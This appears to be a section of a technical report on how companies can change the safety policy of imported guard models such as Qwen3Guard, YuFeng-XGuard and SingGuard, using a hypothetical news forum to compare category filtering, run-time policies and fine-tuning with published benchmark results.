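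One remedy is to judge each guard by its own policy. *Bielik Guard* (2026) does this for guards on Polish user messages. By this standard, the smallest Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 7.82%, so more than nine in ten of its flags were mistakes under Meta's own definitions. Policy differences can't explain that result, although precision is lower when harmful messages are rare. The method is less useful for measuring recall, because finding what each guard missed would require labeling every message under every guard's policy.

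Testers could also give every guard the test's policy as part of the request, but this only helps if the guard follows it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that image guards could often recognise risky content but did not consistently change their verdict on the same image when the policy changed. A guard with this weakness would still fail a political test even with the right rules.

Current evidence suggests that the Western guards score low on PolST mostly because they apply a different policy, while Llama Guard's misses in Taiwan and Singapore come mostly from poor detection of local language. CHILLGuard's test of Chinese prompts probably involves both causes, because it uses official Chinese categories and heavily disguised wording. Qwen3Guard's political false alarms in Taiwan seem to come mainly from a difference in policy, but that conclusion is based on 18 prompts.

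A company that must block certain content by law has a problem whenever its guard misses a message, but the cause of the miss affects how the company can fix the guard. About a thousand local examples corrected most of Llama Guard's misses in Taiwan, where the developers agreed with Meta's categories. A company that wanted Llama Guard to pass PolST would first need Alibaba's rules, which Alibaba has not published in enough detail to reproduce the labels.

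## Changing a guard model's policy after release

A company that runs an imported guard model can keep the model's detection technique and replace some or all of its safety policy. The easiest way is to ignore one of the model's harm categories. The company can also change how it treats the "controversial" label, supply a run-time policy (a written policy sent with each request), or fine-tune the model, which usually takes the most work.

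Suppose a European news forum wants to block violent threats but allow political argument, however rude or mistaken. Three invented comments show what it needs:

- **Argument:** "This government is a disgrace and voters should throw it out."
- **Threat:** "If the minister comes to our town, I'll break her legs."
- **Mixed:** "The minister faked the asylum figures. If she comes to our town, I'll break her legs."

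The forum should publish the first comment and block the other two.

### Ignoring a category

The forum could run Qwen3Guard as released and publish anything the model labels "Politically Sensitive Topics", which takes a line or two of code. OVHcloud tells its customers that they can't change Alibaba's categories but may ignore some of them.

The mixed comment shows how this can fail. Its claim about faked figures could fit Alibaba's political category, which covers false information about government actions, while its threat belongs under "Unethical Acts". According to OVHcloud, Qwen3Guard returns only one category, even for a text that fits several. If it returns the political category, the forum ignores the flag and publishes the threat.

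Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* mostly supports that description. It refers to a single corresponding category for each message, and the team's automatic labelling kept only the category that the Qwen models predicted most often. But the output line is headed "Categories", so the format can hold more than one. The forum should test some mixed comments before relying on either behaviour.

Ignoring "Unethical Acts" as well, to allow rude argument, would make things worse, because the forum would lose much of its protection against threats.

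Llama Guard lists every category that a message violates, so a forum could ignore one category and still act on another. With Qwen3Guard, sending comments with the political label to a moderator or a second guard is safer than publishing them automatically.

SingGuard, a family of guard models from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, has a similar problem built into its categories. The default taxonomy in *SingGuard* puts personal threats against public officials under "Politically Sensitive Content". A forum that ignored this category could leave politicians less protected from threats than other people.

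### Changing the treatment of controversial messages

In loose mode, the forum would publish everything that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial". This might keep some heated arguments from being removed, but it would also let through threats that the guard classifies as borderline, such as "someone should teach her a lesson". Strict mode would block everything with that label.

Loose mode did much worse than strict mode on the multilingual RTP-LX prompts, so a forum with users in many languages has another reason to be careful about using it.

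*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) criticises the "controversial" label because a company must accept or reject all messages with that label together. This criticism overstates the problem, since a forum could block controversial comments under "Violent" and "Unethical Acts" and publish those under politics. The forum would still depend on the guard to choose the right category for a comment that fits more than one.

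Wang and Li's own guard has a different control. Each request specifies the active categories and a threshold for the probability of "unsafe", with suggested values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The threshold sets how high that probability must be for the guard to label content unsafe, but it can't be used to allow insults while prohibiting threats.

### Putting the policy in the request

A run-time policy changes the rules before the guard classifies a message, so the forum doesn't have to discard verdicts afterwards. Llama Guard already accepted other category lists in its template in 2023. When Inan and colleagues gave it OpenAI's categories with descriptions and two to four examples of each, its AUPRC on OpenAI's test set rose to 0.872, slightly above that of OpenAI's own service. Some examples were safe messages that resembled violations. The forum could similarly include a few furious but acceptable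 comments alongside real threats.

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard has a more elaborate version of this feature, called dynamic policy. Its template lists the names of the 28 built-in categories and leaves a space for extra rules. A developer can do three things there:

- add a category, with a name, a one-letter code and a definition
- widen an existing category to cover content that was previously safe
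- narrow an existing category to allow content that was previously unsafe

Only the version with 8 billion parameters supports this, not the lightweight one with 0.6 billion.

The forum could widen "Threats and Intimidation" to mention politicians, and narrow "Social Disruption" and "Extremist Ideological Trends" to calls for violence. It would also have to narrow "Defamation" and "Abusive Curses", which could otherwise include rude arguments. YuFeng-XGuard also returns only one category, but this matters less here because the forum can act on every category once each contains only what it wants to block. It would then block a threat even if the model gave it the wrong label.

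### How YuFeng-XGuard learns to follow new rules

An ordinary guard sees each training text with one fixed label, so it can learn to associate the text with the label and disregard the rules. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes training examples in which the correct label depends on the rules. "The minister is a liar", for instance, is safe under most policies but unsafe under one that bans insults to officials. The developers produced such examples in three stages:

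1. A teacher model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, received a text and its original label. It wrote new rules that either kept the label or reversed it, as instructed.
2. The teacher then received only the text and the new rules, and wrote a fresh verdict with an explanation. This made it less likely to invent a justification for a badly written rule.
3. A more capable model checked whether the verdict followed from the rules. The developers discarded examples on which the two models disagreed.

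YuFeng-XGuard's developers tested it on two benchmarks of their own. One added rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The other widened or narrowed existing categories. The developers compared YuFeng-XGuard with general Qwen3 models and with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard from OpenAI that applies the policy a developer supplies with each request.

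| Model | Added rules: recall | Added rules: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

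YuFeng-XGuard enforced added rules well, but when the developers changed existing categories, 35% of its flags were wrong. If half the items in that test were safe, it wrongly flagged about 48% of the safe items, and gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged about 88%. The benchmark combines changes that widen categories with changes that narrow them, so the errors may come mostly from one kind of change. The forum depends heavily on narrowing categories and should test it separately.

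General Qwen3 models did about as well as YuFeng-XGuard when they wrote out their reasoning first. The main benefit of YuFeng-XGuard's special training is therefore speed, because it lets the model give its verdict in the first token.

One of the developers' examples suggests how narrowing a category can fail. They restricted the terrorism category to texts that glorify leaders of groups that the United Nations or the Chinese government recognises as terrorist. They then gave the guard a text that praised an unnamed armed group for resisting the West. The guard correctly classified it as safe, but its confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to "safe", was only 0.45. The harm categories together had the other 0.55.

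### SingGuard replaces the whole policy

A written policy supplied to SingGuard replaces its default categories, whereas YuFeng-XGuard keeps its built-in list and modifies it. For example, a forum might give SingGuard a single rule against threats of physical harm to anyone, including politicians, with an exemption for insults and calls to resign. Because that policy has no political category, SingGuard should not report one.

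The wording of such a rule affects what the guard labels unsafe. In an example on the *SingGuard* model page, a policy prohibits content "involving" weapons, and the guard labels the question "Where can I buy a gun?" unsafe. Similarly, a forum rule against content "involving violence" could block an ordinary discussion of a war.

Ant Group's training method resembles Alibaba's. The developers edited a rule, for example by adding an exemption or requiring evidence of intent, and then relabelled the same text under the new version. They also varied the rules' wording and order, and sometimes showed the model only one rule, so that it could not rely on a familiar list.

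The developers tested policy changes on 2,000 examples, 500 for each situation in the table. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model from the same family as SingGuard's base model. SingGuard's fast mode gives an immediate verdict, and its slow mode checks the rules one by one in writing.

| Default label | Supplied rules | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
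|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Prohibit it | Unsafe | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe | Don't prohibit it | Safe | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe | Don't prohibit it | Safe | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Safe | Prohibit it | Unsafe | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |

The third row is the most relevant to the forum, which wants to allow content that the default policy prohibits. Even in slow mode, SingGuard wrongly flagged 27.8% of this content, compared with 8.4% of the content in the second row, where the correct verdict was also "safe". The default policy therefore seems to influence verdicts even after a developer removes it.

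Guard training can't be the only cause, because the general Qwen model shows the same pattern, with false positive rates of 26.2% and 5.6%. Some of the disapproval probably comes from the general model's training. SingGuard's training raised accuracy on new prohibitions by 19 points in slow mode but did not improve accuracy on new permissions. But the general model flags less of everything, which helps it wherever the right answer is "safe".

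### Do the old judgements persist?

There is some evidence that a written policy can get one developer's model to apply another developer's rules. *YuFeng-XGuard* tested the American guard gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it the standards that Alibaba had used to label YuFeng-XGuard's training data. On responses from S-Eval, the benchmark that YuFeng-XGuard's taxonomy is based on, gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 86.9, compared with 78.5 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode and 54.6 for Llama Guard 3, neither of which was given the standards. The standards probably helped, though gpt-oss-safeguard is also a larger model. Few of S-Eval's categories are political, so the result is only weak evidence about political rules.

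A more direct test is to delete only the rule that a message violates and check whether the guard stops flagging the message. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran this test on DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard that other researchers had trained to follow supplied policies. DynaGuard switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. A general model, Qwen3-4B, switched in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first.

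Qwen3-4B without reasoning is a poor comparison because it was bad at finding violations even with the full policy (an F1 of 26.9, against 56.6 for DynaGuard). With reasoning, its F1 rose to 55.1, close to DynaGuard's, and it still switched more than twice as often as DynaGuard. Specialised safety training may therefore make a model less responsive to rule changes, even when it is meant to make the model more responsive.

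DynaGuard's output still depended partly on the policy. When Li and colleagues deleted every rule, the F1 of all three models fell below 6 because they labelled nearly everything safe. Perhaps the presence of any rules led DynaGuard to look for harm in general, largely regardless of which harms the rules covered. Changing the order of the rules also lowered its accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that general models used as safety judges changed some verdicts when the researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning. The model most sensitive to rewording under one policy was the least sensitive under another, so the forum would have to test its own policy wording.

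*CourtGuard* (2026) goes further, arguing that a model trained to refuse medical advice needs costly retraining to adapt to a policy that allows general wellness suggestions. The results for SingGuard and Qwen3-4B contradict this as a general claim, since both models often accepted content once the rules allowed it. But a forum can't assume that a model will always accept what its written rules allow.

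No published study appears to have tested how often a Chinese guard model still flags political argument when given a rule that allows it. The forum could run this test itself. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a useful method, which includes replacing the violated rule with one that permits the same behaviour. If the guard flags "This government is a disgrace" under a rule that expressly allows criticism of governments, a vague policy is unlikely to be the cause.

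### The cost in time

Checking an item against a policy more carefully takes longer. *SingGuard* reports an average of 0.43 seconds per item in fast mode and 7.28 seconds in slow mode. At those speeds, processing 10,000 comments one at a time on the same hardware would take about 1.2 hours in fast mode and 20 hours in slow mode. A forum might accept a seven-second wait before a comment appears, but a chatbot's users probably would not accept that wait for a reply.

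SingGuard's hybrid mode reasons only when the first verdict is uncertain. It compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and stops if the more likely one has a large enough share of their total. Hybrid mode took 0.67 seconds on average, and its accuracy on the policy-change test was 73.8%, close to slow mode's 74.2%.

Li and colleagues' guard replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text, and then names the violated rule. It ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with reasoning and averaged 84.5% accuracy on their main tests. *PolicyShiftGuard* found that image guards with written reasoning were often much slower but not correspondingly better at following a changed policy.

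### Correcting or retraining the guard

A forum that isn't satisfied with a written policy can correct the guard's verdicts before trying fine-tuning. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes an add-on that uses a guard's internal numbers to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with the company's policy. It reverses the verdicts most likely to be wrong, without changing the guard's weights. The add-on improved agreement with the company's policy for all three guards on both datasets, and caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that a guard had missed. The forum would need access to the guard's weights, which Qwen3Guard provides.

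Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The forum would label its own comments, marking plenty of angry political arguments as safe and threats against politicians as unsafe. Including both would help keep the guard from flagging comments just for being political. The dataset need not be huge, since the project that produced TWGuard corrected most of Llama Guard's misses in Taiwan with about a thousand local examples. But if the forum later changed its rules, it might have to relabel the data and train again.

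The same methods can make a guard stricter. One sample policy in *YuFeng-XGuard* bans any topic related to guns, even when the chatbot refuses to answer. A company could ban any mention of a government just as easily.

A small community project did something similar by fine-tuning. *VirbiusGuard*, by the developer i1see1you, describes a guard made from the smallest Qwen3Guard, with training labels that count any mention of politics or religion, even a neutral one, as a violation. According to the developer, allowing neutral discussion would require relabeling the training data and retraining the model. The model's page showed only six downloads in the previous month, so the project illustrates what fine-tuning can do but isn't evidence that the practice is common.

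VirbiusGuard's published scores don't show how often this strictness leads it to block harmless prompts. On 463 unsafe prompts, it missed 0.6%, compared with 17.1% for the original Qwen3Guard. Both models wrongly flagged six of the 37 safe prompts (16.2%), but with so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 31%. The test also uses the strict definition of political content, so blocking a neutral question about an election counts as a success.

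Fine-tuning also removed one of the easier ways to adjust the model. VirbiusGuard's instructions treat "unsafe" and "controversial" alike, and it outputs only whether a message violates a rule and which category applies, so the forum could not switch to loose mode to publish "This government is a disgrace". The forum could ignore the political category, but VirbiusGuard reports only one category per message. If it labelled the mixed comment as political, the forum might publish the threat too.
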